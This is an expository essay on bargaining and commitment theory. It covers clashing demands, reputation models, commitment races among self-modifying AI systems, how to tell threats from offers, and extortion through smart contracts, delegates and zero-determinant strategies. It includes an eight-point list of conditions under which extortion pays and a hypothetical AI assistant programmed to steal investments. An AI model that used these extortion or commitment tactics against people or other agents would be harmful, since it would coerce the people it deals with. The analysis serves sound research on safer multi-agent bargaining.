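Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model in 1982. Two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player decides whether to stick to their own or accept the other's offer. A player who backs down suffers a penalty. Neither player knows how large the penalties are when they make their demands, and each later learns only their own. For example, a minister may promise not to back down and only later find out how much voters would resent it if she did.

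Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, analyzes a simple version. With probability *q*, a player would lose more by backing down than everything at stake, and so won't back down. Otherwise, the player loses nothing by backing down. If both players can back down without loss and both do, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.

Suppose two players are dividing $10, get nothing if they disagree, and each have a 20% chance of being stuck. If player 2 demands $5, player 1 can make a safe demand of $5 or a risky one of $6:

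| Who is stuck | Chance | Player 1 gets by demanding $5 | Player 1 gets by demanding $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 5 | 0 |
| Only player 1 | 16% | 5 | 6 |
| Only player 2 | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 64% | 5 | 5.50 |
| Average | | 5 | 5.28 |

So the equal split is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both players demand $6, or in general a share of (1 + *q*)/2. They then get nothing in 4% of cases and average $4.80 each, less than the $5 each would have had if neither could commit.

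Dutta proves that an equilibrium with some risk of disagreement exists for every *q* between 0 and 1, and that every equilibrium carries this risk if *q* is below one half. Crawford had found much the same, and also that equilibria without this risk typically exist when players are likely to be stuck with their demands, because a greedy demand is then too dangerous. Reliable commitments can therefore be safer than unreliable ones, but they aren't always. With *q* at 60%, there is still an equilibrium in which both players demand $8 and get nothing 36% of the time.

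The results depend on treating the cost of backing down as either zero or prohibitive. In Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, the cost can take any value in a range, and both players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Disagreement never occurs in equilibrium if they face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

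A greedy demand strengthens the other player's commitment. If player 1 demands $9, player 2 has only $1 to gain by conceding, so even a small cost of backing down will make him hold to his own demand. If she demands $6, he has $4 to gain and will concede more readily. So when demands clash, the player who asked for less tends to win, and each player would rather be the one who asked for less.

Dutta's example of costs that become public is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would take. Huge rallies then showed that Hazare would lose all credibility if he retreated, while the government had less to lose, and the government backed down.

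### When both players demand everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2008. In their model, a commitment succeeds or fails by chance, whatever the player demands, and a player whose commitment fails must back down. Attempting a commitment may have a small cost. Dutta reports that both players then demand the entire surplus in equilibrium. If each commitment succeeds with probability *q*, both players get nothing with probability *q*².

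Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain why bargainers don't commit to moderate demands. If B stays flexible, A does best by committing to take nearly everything. If B has committed to take nearly everything, A has little to lose from a clash, so even a small chance that B's commitment will fail makes it worthwhile for A to commit to a conflicting demand, in the hope that only A's commitment will hold.

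Suppose A and B are dividing $10, commitments succeed 90% of the time, and two uncommitted players split the money equally. If B tries to claim everything, A averages 50 cents by staying flexible. If she also tries to claim everything, she averages 95 cents before costs, so she will do this if an attempt costs less than 45 cents. Both players reason this way, and they get nothing 81% of the time.

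Two commitments to $5 each would be much better, but the cost of committing makes them unstable. If B commits to taking $5, A can get her $5 without committing and save the cost. B then has no reason to limit himself to $5.

Commitments that never fail don't solve this problem. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) find that if such commitments have a small cost, either one player gets the whole surplus or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, the players disagree with high probability. Consider a simplified game in which each player either claims all $10 or stays flexible. If a commitment costs 10 cents, each player in the symmetric equilibrium claims everything 98% of the time, so they clash in 96% of cases. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

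Whether this result or Dutta's more hopeful one applies seems to depend on how the commitment can fail. A program that sometimes crashes fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because its chance of crashing doesn't depend on how much it demands. A politician who has staked a reputation fits Dutta's model better. People may also behave less aggressively than the theory predicts. In the experiments in *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, people who could commit before receiving an offer exploited this power, but less than predicted.

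A fixed order of moves can prevent incompatible demands. In Miettinen and Perea's model, two players take turns proposing a division, and before each proposal both can commit to a minimum they will accept. These commitments last for one round and reduce a player's payoff slightly more the higher they are. The proposer has no reason to commit, because she does best to offer exactly the responder's minimum, provided that is better for her than waiting. So only the responder commits, and they agree immediately. This outcome is efficient but can be very unequal. If there is only one round and both get nothing without a deal, the responder takes everything. With many rounds and patient players, the split is nearly equal.

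Adding players makes clashes harder to avoid. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies groups of three or more that need unanimous consent, as the European Union does for some decisions. In these groups, an equilibrium with inefficient delay always exists, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. If a proposal needs the consent of all but one player, the delay disappears, because anyone who demands too much risks being left out of the deal. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs it lacks this protection against delay.

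### Whether stubbornness selects an outcome

Clashes might at least teach players which demands are worth making. Abreu and Pearce (2007) study bargainers who each see a small chance that the other is inflexible rather than rational. An inflexible player announces a demand and an action, then sticks to both until the other gives in. A rational player can make the same announcement and hope to pass as inflexible.

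If the announced demands clash, the players enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to accept the offer on the table. They collect the payoffs from their actions in the meantime. In equilibrium, an ordinary player gives in at a random moment, at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. If *r* is the interest rate, A's rate is:

*r* × (what A offers B − what B gets while waiting) / (what B demands − what A offers B)

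The top of the fraction is what B loses by waiting, and the bottom is what he gains if A gives in. If he loses a lot by waiting and would gain little, he will wait only if A is likely to give in soon.

Giving in at a high rate is an advantage. The sooner an ordinary A would have given in, the more likely it is that an A who holds out is inflexible, so her reputation for inflexibility grows faster. In equilibrium, both players' reputations must reach certainty at the same time, so the player whose reputation grows more slowly must give in at the very start with some probability.

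In the table below, A and B can share, keep or harm as before, and a contract can include payments. Each player initially believes there is a one in a thousand chance that the other is inflexible.

| A demands, and meanwhile | B demands, and meanwhile | A's rate | B's rate | Who gives in at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7, harms | $5, keeps | 3*r* | 2*r* | B, 90% of the time |
| $7, keeps | $5, keeps | 0.5*r* | 1.5*r* | A, 99% of the time |
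| $9, harms | $3, keeps | 2*r* | 3*r* | A, 90% of the time |

A can get $7 if she harms B while she waits, but not if she merely keeps. If she asks for $9 and B asks for only $3, she loses. A's strongest position is to demand $7 and harm, and B's is to demand $3 and keep, as Nash's theory of threats prescribes.

Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance that each player is inflexible approaches zero, the payoffs of ordinary players converge to Nash's threat solution. This requires each side to have at least one kind of inflexible player who makes Nash's demand and carries out Nash's threat. The other kinds matter little, even if some follow complicated plans that change over time. The theorem narrows an enormous range of equilibria to one, and the players usually agree almost at once.

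The same reasoning can be applied when the players insist on different fairness rules. When neither player gets anything while waiting, it predicts the ordinary Nash outcome, which is (6, 4) on the frontier. If A poses as a believer in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B as an egalitarian, A's reputation grows almost twice as fast as B's, and with the same initial doubts B gives in at the start more than 95% of the time. B would do better to ask for the Nash rule's 4 instead of 4.5, because A would then give in at the start more than 90% of the time.

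Abreu and Pearce (2015) give Nash's solution a firmer basis by developing a suggestion Nash made about choosing among equilibria but never pursued. Their argument also extends to games whose circumstances change at random over time. Enforceable contracts are important for these results. In the 2007 model, a player who gives in knows exactly what they will get. Without such contracts, players would have to rely on each other's future behaviour, and many equilibria would return.

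### Players who only look stubborn

Abreu and Pearce also assume that inflexible players announce truthfully what they will do. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, shows how much depends on this assumption. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose the only inflexible players are "tough" ones, who defect, demand 1 and never accept less. Then each ordinary player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by imitating them, and the equal split is the only equilibrium outcome.

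Wolitzky then adds "soft" players, who begin as tough players do but may later accept any offer that leaves them with at least 0. Suppose only one in *K* of the inflexible players is tough. An opponent who meets a player posing as tough now has a reason to hold out for the maximum of 2, because the player may be soft. Wolitzky sets the rate at which soft players give in so that waiting for 2 is exactly as good as accepting 1 immediately.

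As time passes without a concession, the opponent becomes more confident that the player is tough, and accepts 1 once no ordinary players can remain. This happens after (log *K*)/*r* years, where log is the natural logarithm and *r* is the annual interest rate. If *K* is 10 and *r* is 5%, it takes about 46 years. Getting 1 after that wait is worth only 1/*K*, or 0.1, at the start. An ordinary player would rather admit to being ordinary and accept any deal worth more than that. Every efficient division that gives each player between 1/*K* and 2 − 1/*K* can then be an equilibrium. In this example, the range is 0.1 to 1.9.

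The general theorem covers any finite game. Wolitzky shows that, whatever the beliefs about inflexible players, adding enough soft ones without changing the total probability of inflexibility makes possible almost every efficient division that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. He acknowledges that the soft players must be common relative to the tough ones. But a negotiator seldom knows how many apparently stubborn people would eventually give in, so the objection seems serious for human bargaining.

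It also matters why a player refuses to back down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), everyone knows from the start what penalty each player faces for backing down, and the penalty increases with the amount conceded. If the demands clash and neither player concedes, they make new demands in the next period. If the two players would always abandon a plan when another would be better for both, they agree immediately.

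In the one-period version of this model, from Dutta's 2012 work, suppose the players divide $10 and each loses *k* dollars for every dollar they concede. If *k* is 1, each player can get anything from $3.33 to $6.67 in equilibrium. If *k* is 9, the range narrows to between $4.74 and $5.26. More extreme splits fail because the player who gets less could demand a little more and force the other to back down. As the costs grow without limit, only one split remains. This is an equal split if the players' costs are equal, but if backing down costs one player twice as much as the other, the player with the higher cost gets twice as much.

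In the 2023 model, a single outcome likewise remains when players lose a great deal by backing down. It is the proportional solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. This solution fixes the ratio between the players' gains, which here depends on how patient they are and how much each loses by backing down. If A and B are alike in both respects, the ratio is one to one, and they get 4.5 each on the frontier. So they would reach the egalitarian outcome B demands if stubbornness came from the losses of backing down, but the Nash outcome if it came from doubts about whether a player was rational.

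The model of Abreu and Pearce does not suit conditional commitments if B can read the whole of A's program, although it might seem to, because the commitments are visible and Wolitzky's soft players could not hide among the tough ones. B can see what A has committed to, so he doesn't have to guess whether she will back down, and she has no reputation to build. Her best hope is then to have committed before he did.

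### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo described this incentive in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents who choose whatever seems to have the best consequences may want to commit as early as possible, but committing too early can be disastrous for everyone. He was especially concerned about AI systems that can modify themselves.

The players race to commit because learning about the other's commitment can be a disadvantage. If A learns that B has irrevocably demanded 4.5, her best response is to accept 4.5 herself. B can foresee this, so he gains by committing before she does. A can protect herself by committing to 6.25 before she learns anything about B, and B has the same reason to hurry. In Schelling's example, the players clashed because the mail was slow, whereas here they would choose not to read their mail even if it arrived instantly.

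Hurrying also makes the commitments worse, because a player who commits early has had less time to work out the frontier, consider which rules the other might think fair, or add conditions for unexpected cases. A could commit to insisting on 6.25 unless B has already committed to something else. This avoids a clash, but B then learns that he will get his way if he commits first.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if another action looks better now. Such an agent seems to have less need to race to commit first, because it can act as if it had made the right commitments at the beginning. If B can foresee that A will refuse unreasonable demands no matter when they were made, he gains nothing by making one early.

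But two updateless agents can still clash if they start with different beliefs. A's best policy is to insist on 6.25 if she initially thinks B is less than 16% likely to insist, and B's is to insist on 4.5 if he initially thinks A is less than 9% likely to insist. If both start out this optimistic, both will insist. An ordinary player who then saw the other's commitment could still give way, but an updateless agent would ignore it if that was its policy.

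The initial beliefs can also reward stubbornness. If A expects to meet many simple players who can't change their demands, she may do best by giving in to them. Other players would then benefit from becoming just as rigid.

Another difficulty is that real agents have to think to work out their best policies, and thinking about B may reveal to A what he will do. A then has to decide whether this counts as something she has learned. If it does, she may prefer to settle on a policy before thinking much about B, which would give the advantage to whoever stopped thinking first. Updatelessness probably helps agents who start with similar beliefs and a shared idea of what is reasonable, but those agents were already less likely to clash.

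### Time to withdraw

One proposed remedy is a delay before commitments become binding, so that players who committed without knowing each other's commitments can discover the clash and withdraw. In Schelling's example, an offer would become final a week after the letter arrived instead of at signing.

If A has announced 6.25 and B has announced 4.5, each has to choose between insisting and being flexible, with the payoffs in the earlier table. Each still wants the other to withdraw. If both hold out until the last moment, they get nothing, but this happens only 1.5% of the time if they randomise as in the equilibrium above. Without the delay, two such commitments would fail every time.

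The waiting period works only if players can't escape it. If A can bind herself not to withdraw, she will do so at once, and the players will be racing again, this time to be the first to give up the right to withdraw. A court or platform would have to refuse to enforce any commitment that had not gone through the full waiting period. If the commitments still clashed at the end, it could also void both and let the players try again.

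Charging a fee for withdrawing would also affect the division. In Dutta's one-period model, any split of the $10 is possible if withdrawing is free. If both players face the same fee and it rises steeply with the amount conceded, only splits close to $5 each remain possible. If one player's fee were higher, that player would get the larger share.

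## Telling a threat from an offer, and seeing when commitment makes threats pay

A waiting period or a withdrawal fee helps when two players have both demanded too much. It does little when A commits to harming B unless he pays her, because B may pay, and then no demands clash. A court or platform could refuse to enforce such a threat, but it would first have to distinguish the threat from an ordinary offer. "I will share if you pay me $3" and "I will harm you unless you pay me $3" both make A's behaviour depend on what B does.

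### Three definitions of a threat

Philosophers and game theorists have mostly used three definitions:

- Expectation: a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves B worse off than he would have been in the normal course of events.
- Entitlement: a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves B worse off than he has a right to be.
- Motive: a proposal is a threat if it commits A to an act that harms B and that she would choose only in order to influence him.

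The first two focus on the threatened person, so they need a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of a passerby who hands her wallet to a robber. She may expect to keep her money, want to keep it or have a right to keep it. Without a baseline, it would be hard to distinguish the robber from a collector who asks a very high price for a first edition.

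Under the motive definition, whether an act is a threat depends on what the threatener wants. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a version in which a threat is a harmful act that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". In their example, Alice says she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Schelling made a similar distinction. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only describing its own incentives, but a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would rather not strike.

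The definitions give different answers in three common cases:

| Is it a threat? | Refusing to trade | Punishing a broken agreement | Harming B unless he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | No, unless B could count on better terms | Depends on whether the baseline includes the agreement | Yes, unless A harms him routinely |
| Entitlement | No, unless A owes him the trade | No, if he freely accepted a reasonable penalty | Yes, if he has a right not to be harmed |
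| Motive | Only if A would rather trade than refuse | Yes, if punishing costs A more than it brings her | Yes |

Suppose A refuses to share unless B pays her $3. If he says no, both keep and he gets $2, the same as he would have got without her proposal. But if they have split the money equally for years, he expects $5, and her new terms leave him worse off than usual. Under Robert Nozick's theory, which uses the normal course of events as the baseline, her proposal then seems to be a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a worse offer, as *Coercion* (2026) explains. Frankfurt proposed that the baseline should be what the recipient would have without the proposer's contribution. For B, this would be the $2 he gets without A's cooperation.

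The motive definition has a problem too, because it counts as threats some refusals that most people would call hard bargaining. If B's final offer is an even split, A loses $3 by turning it down. So if she binds herself to refuse anything below $8, she commits to an act she would choose only to influence him. Schelling's house buyer does the same when he commits himself to paying no more than $16,000.

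Suppose both have signed a contract for an even split, with Harm as the penalty, and B breaks it. The penalty leaves him worse off than if he had never signed, but no worse off than he could expect after breaking the contract. If he signed freely, he has little right to complain. Under the motive definition, the penalty is still a threat, because carrying it out costs A a dollar. A $3 fine payable to her would not be a threat, because she would be glad to collect it.

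Harm is a threat under all three definitions in the running example, but the definitions can disagree if the facts change. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave has a right to. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes a case in which the two baselines give the opposite answers. A drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 now demands $20 and a disagreeable favour. This is a threat by the first baseline, because it is worse than the addict expects, and an offer by the second, because nobody has a right to the drug. Nozick considered both proposals threats, and suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

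The people in these examples disagree only about what to compare the outcome with, since they agree on what will happen and what it is worth to each person. In bargaining, people have a financial reason to disagree about the comparison, because B gets a smaller share if his disagreement payoff is lower.

### A test that uses the payoffs

The motive definition seems the most useful one for checking a contract or a program, because the checker doesn't have to decide who has a right to what. For each thing B might do, the checker finds A's best reply and compares it with the action A's instruction prescribes. If they are the same, A is only warning B of what she would do anyway. If the prescribed action is worse for her than her best reply, it is a promise when it leaves B better off than that reply would, and a threat when it leaves B worse off.

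| If B | A's best reply | A's instruction | Cost to A | Effect on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Keep (7, 0) | Share (5, 5) | 2 | gains 5 | Promise |
| Keeps | Keep (2, 2) | Keep (2, 2) | 0 | none | Warning |
| Keeps | Keep (2, 2) | Harm (1, −3) | 1 | loses 5 | Threat |

To allow hard bargaining, the checker can fail an instruction only if it could also leave B with less than he would get if nobody could commit. Refusing to trade leaves him with $2 and passes, while Harm leaves him with −$3 and fails. This condition requires a baseline again, but the checker can calculate it if the game has a single equilibrium. A penalty for breaking an agreement can still fail the test, so someone has to decide separately which threats to permit.

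The test also identifies threats that look like gifts. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies offers of the form "pay me a fee, or I will pay you whenever you choose X". In the earlier version of Chicken, when only one driver swerves, that driver gets $1 and the other gets $5. Suppose both get $4 if both swerve, and driver 1 expects to go straight and win until an outsider promises to pay driver 1 $1.50 for swerving. Swerving is now better for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 can safely go straight, and driver 1 ends up with $2.50 instead of $5. Driver 1 would therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid the gift. The promise is a threat if it comes from an outsider who gains nothing by it, whereas driver 2 would want to make the same promise anyway, because it would earn driver 2 $3.50 instead of $1.

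Threats can also be divided into deterrent threats, meant to stop someone from acting, and compellent threats, meant to make them act, a distinction Bastianello and Ismail credit to Steven Brams. If A and B have already agreed to share, A can say "I will harm you if you keep" to deter B from breaking the agreement. If they have not, the same threat is compellent, because B would have to start sharing. Complying with a deterrent threat usually leaves B where he was. With a compellent threat, A has to state how much B must give and by when, and can come back later and ask for more.

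### How commitment makes Harm pay

Without commitment, B has no reason to believe that A will harm him, because she would lose a dollar by doing it.

Suppose that only A can commit, and that B sees her commitment before he acts. She offers him a contract under which both share and he pays her $7.99, and she commits to harming him if he doesn't sign. If he signs, he loses $2.99. If he refuses, the best he can do is keep, which loses him $3, so he signs. A gets $12.99, which is the $10 that cooperation produces plus $2.99 of B's own money.

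A's gain depends heavily on what she can commit to:

| What A can bind herself to | Her best commitment | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2 | 2 |
| One action | Keep | 2 | 2 |
| One action and payments to B | Keep, and pay B just over $2 to share | almost 5 | just over 2 |
| An action that depends on B's action | Keep if B shares, harm him if he keeps | 7 | 0 |
| An action that depends on whether B signs a contract to pay her | Share if he signs, otherwise harm him | almost 13 | just over −3 |

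Committing to Harm unconditionally would not help A, because B would keep and she would get $1. She has to make the harm depend on what he does. According to Schelling, such a commitment leaves the other person the last clear chance to avoid the damage. It works best if it leaves A no room for judgement, because once the threat has failed, both players would prefer to find a loophole.

Schelling also pointed out that a threat need not hurt its target more than its maker. A driver can threaten to smash someone's old car with his own new one. In Nash's theory of threats, A gains only if Harm costs B more than it costs her, but here she would get $12.99 even if harming him cost her $5, as long as he was certain to sign. If he might refuse, her cost matters. If Harm costs her $1, she expects to get more than a safe $5 when the chance that he signs is above one third.

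A could have used the same punishment clause to support an even split. "Harm B unless he signs" works for any contract that leaves B with at least −$3, whether it gives each player $5 or gives A $13 and B −$3. In Bastianello and Ismail's general proof, the target outcome can also change while the punishment stays the same.

This makes it hard to ban extortion by banning punishment. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) shows that players who meet only once can use smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, to copy the "trigger" strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games. In some games, including ones where players contribute to a public good, they can do this without risk. A ban on punishment clauses could also block these contracts.

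A limit on the severity of punishment might work better. A can enforce an even split by threatening to keep, since B would then get $2 instead of $5. She needs to threaten Harm if she wants him to accept less than $2. She may also need it if she could fail to notice that he has cheated. If he keeps while she shares, he gets $7, so a penalty of Keep deters him only if she catches him at least 40% of the time. With Harm as the penalty, 20% is enough. A harsh penalty therefore isn't proof of extortion, but someone who wants one in a contract for an even split should be able to explain why.

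### Who commits first

If B can commit first, he can bind himself to keep unless A signs a contract that gives her $2.01 and him $7.99. She signs, because she can get at most $2 by refusing, and harming him would only cost her money. The order of commitment therefore changes each player's payoff by almost $11, more than they can earn together by cooperating.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for players to remove some of their own future moves. If one player has a contract, the result is a standard leader–follower game. If two players have contracts, the first contract can respond to the contents of the second, so the leader can punish the follower for choosing a contract the leader doesn't want. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy a contract that commits them to nothing.

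*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example that closely resembles Harm. Player 2 has a coin and chooses whether to give it to player 1. Player 1 can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never start the war. If player 1 can deploy a contract that automatically starts the war unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over.

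When two players take turns and see each other's moves, a simple procedure finds every outcome a leader can obtain this way. Where the follower must choose between two branches of the game, the leader can force an outcome on one branch if she can make the other end worse for the follower. In the coin game, she can force any outcome except the war.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if allowing players to commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compare two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until delivery. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer loses the deposit. With more than two players, checking for such attacks can be computationally infeasible, so a platform may not be able to certify every game it hosts.

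Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. The proof implies that letting the victim commit last does not stop an attack that already works. If A has committed to Harm, B gains nothing from being able to commit after her.

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) notes that on a blockchain, the system that orders transactions also orders the contracts, possibly at random. If a fair lottery decided who went first, A and B would get about $7.50 and $2.50 on average, the same split as when the minmax payoffs are the disagreement point. But if either could buy an earlier place, each would be willing to pay almost $11 for it.

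### Who can see the commitment

A's commitment can influence B only if B knows about it. A player who can read the other's instructions can therefore be easier to threaten, although reading them can also build trust.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what they will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from the company Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, they share a profit of $50,000, but Bobble could program it to steal everything. Without simulation, Alice refuses. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which it steals 7% of the time and she simulates it five times out of six. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Cheap simulation makes it possible for both players to gain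 in this way whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

In other games, it hurts the player who simulates:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row: Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for them whatever the row player does. The row player responds with Down and gets 2. If the row player can simulate for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player chooses Right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with Up, and the row player gets 1. If someone paid the row player to simulate, only the second equilibrium would remain. Subsidised simulation also removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator in Chicken.

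Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, two people are considering starting a business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can learn the password by simulation, the first expects to be robbed and refuses to start the business. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and Sauerberg, 2024), finds that simulation is less helpful if it reveals only the probabilities of the other player's actions, and not which action they will take. It may then fail to benefit both players even in games like Alice's.

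These models don't fully cover threats like Harm. The 2023 paper assumes that a simulator always chooses the best reply to what they learn, so A would never punish B after simulating him. Seeing A's action in advance would not change what B does either, because he keeps no matter what she does. Harm can influence him only if he sees the rule that makes her action depend on his.

A short program can make such a rule visible. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that other agents cannot interpret the millions of parameters in a neural network, but that language models can interpret source code. A threatener can check whether B has complied without working out what his program would do. As Landis and Schwartzbach point out, her contract can demand that he deploy one exact text and check that his program matches it.

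### Delegates with the power to threaten

A player who cannot write an enforceable contract may still be able to appoint someone who would willingly carry out a threat. In *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, Segendorff (1998) studies two countries that each divide their resources between something that benefits only them, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting emissions. In each country, a decision-maker appoints an agent to negotiate. The agents earn a fixed wage and act on their own preferences.

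In one of Segendorff's numerical examples, both decision-makers would spend 80% of their country's resources on cutting emissions if they acted alone. The outcome depends on whether the agents also control what happens when talks fail:

| Arrangement | Share the negotiator would choose alone | Share agreed | Each decision-maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiations | – | 80% (not agreed) | 1.278 |
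| Decision-makers negotiate themselves | 80% | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents negotiate, decision-makers choose if talks fail | 72% | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents negotiate and choose if talks fail | 50% | 75% | 1.223 |

If agents control what happens after talks break down, each decision-maker has a reason to appoint someone who cares less about emissions. The other country's agent then has more to lose from a breakdown and concedes more. Both decision-makers do this and end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the decision-makers choose how much authority to give their agents, and in equilibrium they give them full authority.

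An agent who cuts spending to 50% after a breakdown is doing what he prefers, so his behaviour alone would pass the payoff test. Appointing him is the threat, because the decision-maker would choose such an agent only to influence the other country. A platform that screens for threats would therefore have to check how players choose and pay their delegates, as well as the instructions they give them.

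### Extortion in repeated games

In a repeated game, a player can pressure the other without a contract by following a fixed strategy. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that guarantee one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. In each round of their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

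Player X decides what to do by looking only at the previous round. She cooperates with probability *p*₁ if both cooperated, *p*₂ if only she did, *p*₃ if only Y did, and *p*₄ if neither did. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these four ways over a long game. X cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all rounds. Her rule gives the same share as *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄, because nearly every round is also the round after another. So, whatever Y does:

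(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0

X can now choose her probabilities so that the number multiplying each *v* equals *φ*[(X's payoff − 1) − *χ*(Y's payoff − 1)] for that outcome. This requires:

- *p*₁ = 1 − 2*φ*(*χ* − 1)
- *p*₂ = 1 − *φ*(4*χ* + 1)
- *p*₃ = *φ*(*χ* + 4)
- *p*₄ = 0

The number *χ*, which is at least 1, is the extortion factor. The number *φ* must be positive and no larger than 1/(4*χ* + 1), so that all four values are valid probabilities. If *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the players' average payoffs, the equation becomes:

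*s*ₓ − 1 = *χ*(*s*ᵧ − 1)

X's gain over mutual defection is *χ* times Y's, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson derive this result by setting a determinant to zero, so they call such strategies zero-determinant strategies. They also prove that Y cannot change this ratio by remembering more of the game than X does.

With a factor of 3 and *φ* at 1/26, X cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. If Y always cooperates, X averages about 3.73 and Y averages 1.91. If Y always defects, both end up with 1. Y's best response is to always cooperate, although X then gains three times as much as Y does, measured from the payoff of 1. A factor of 1 can produce tit for tat, in which X copies Y's last move and both average the same payoff.

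This kind of extortion is closer to refusing to trade than to Harm. X takes most of the gains from cooperation, but if Y gives her what she wants, he still averages at least the 1 he would get from mutual defection.

X's strategy works as a commitment only if Y treats it as fixed. Press and Dyson imagine that X sets her strategy and goes to lunch. Resisting then lowers Y's score without changing her strategy, so if he adjusts his behaviour only to raise his own score, he will learn to cooperate. If he thinks that X is watching and might change her mind, he can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, and the game becomes an ultimatum that he may reject. X also needs enough rounds for Y to learn that cooperating raises his score. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion did better than generosity when the game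 was long and people knew they were playing against a computer.

### When a commitment scheme makes extortion pay

Extortion is likely to pay if all of the following are true:

1. A can do something that leaves B worse off than he would be if nobody could commit.
2. She can bind herself to do it even though she would rather not, and neither she nor anyone B could pay can cancel the commitment.
3. Her commitment can depend on what B does or signs. Alternatively, she can appoint a delegate who wants to carry out the threat.
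4. B learns of the commitment, and of what would satisfy it, while he can still comply.
5. She commits before B has bound himself to refuse.
6. B has something to give her, such as money or a change in his own behaviour.
7. She can verify that he has complied, if only by checking that he has signed a particular text.
8. B believes that refusing will not change her mind, and she thinks he is likely enough to give in to make up for the cost of carrying out the threat if he refuses.

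## Refusing threats without losing good agreements

Extortion is unprofitable for A if she is sure that B will refuse, because harming him leaves her with $1, compared with $2 without any agreement and $5 from an even split. So B could protect himself by making it known that he never gives in to threats. But if A demands $7 anyway and harms him when he refuses, he ends up with −$3 instead of the $3 he would have had by giving in.

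### Never giving in

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to one extortionist encourages others to try, while agreeing to an ordinary bargain does not encourage anyone to harm you. This may explain why many people feel strongly that they should never give in to extortion. If everyone who might threaten B knows that he never gives in and acts accordingly, nobody threatens him, so he loses nothing by the policy.

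The policy fails if A has already committed. Her device will then harm B whatever he has resolved to do, so refusing can no longer influence her, though it may discourage other people from threatening him.

It also fails if A doesn't notice the refusal. She may be unable to read B's program, or may not believe it. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers AI systems that can verify each other's commitments only after a delay, which could hide a refusal from a threatener.

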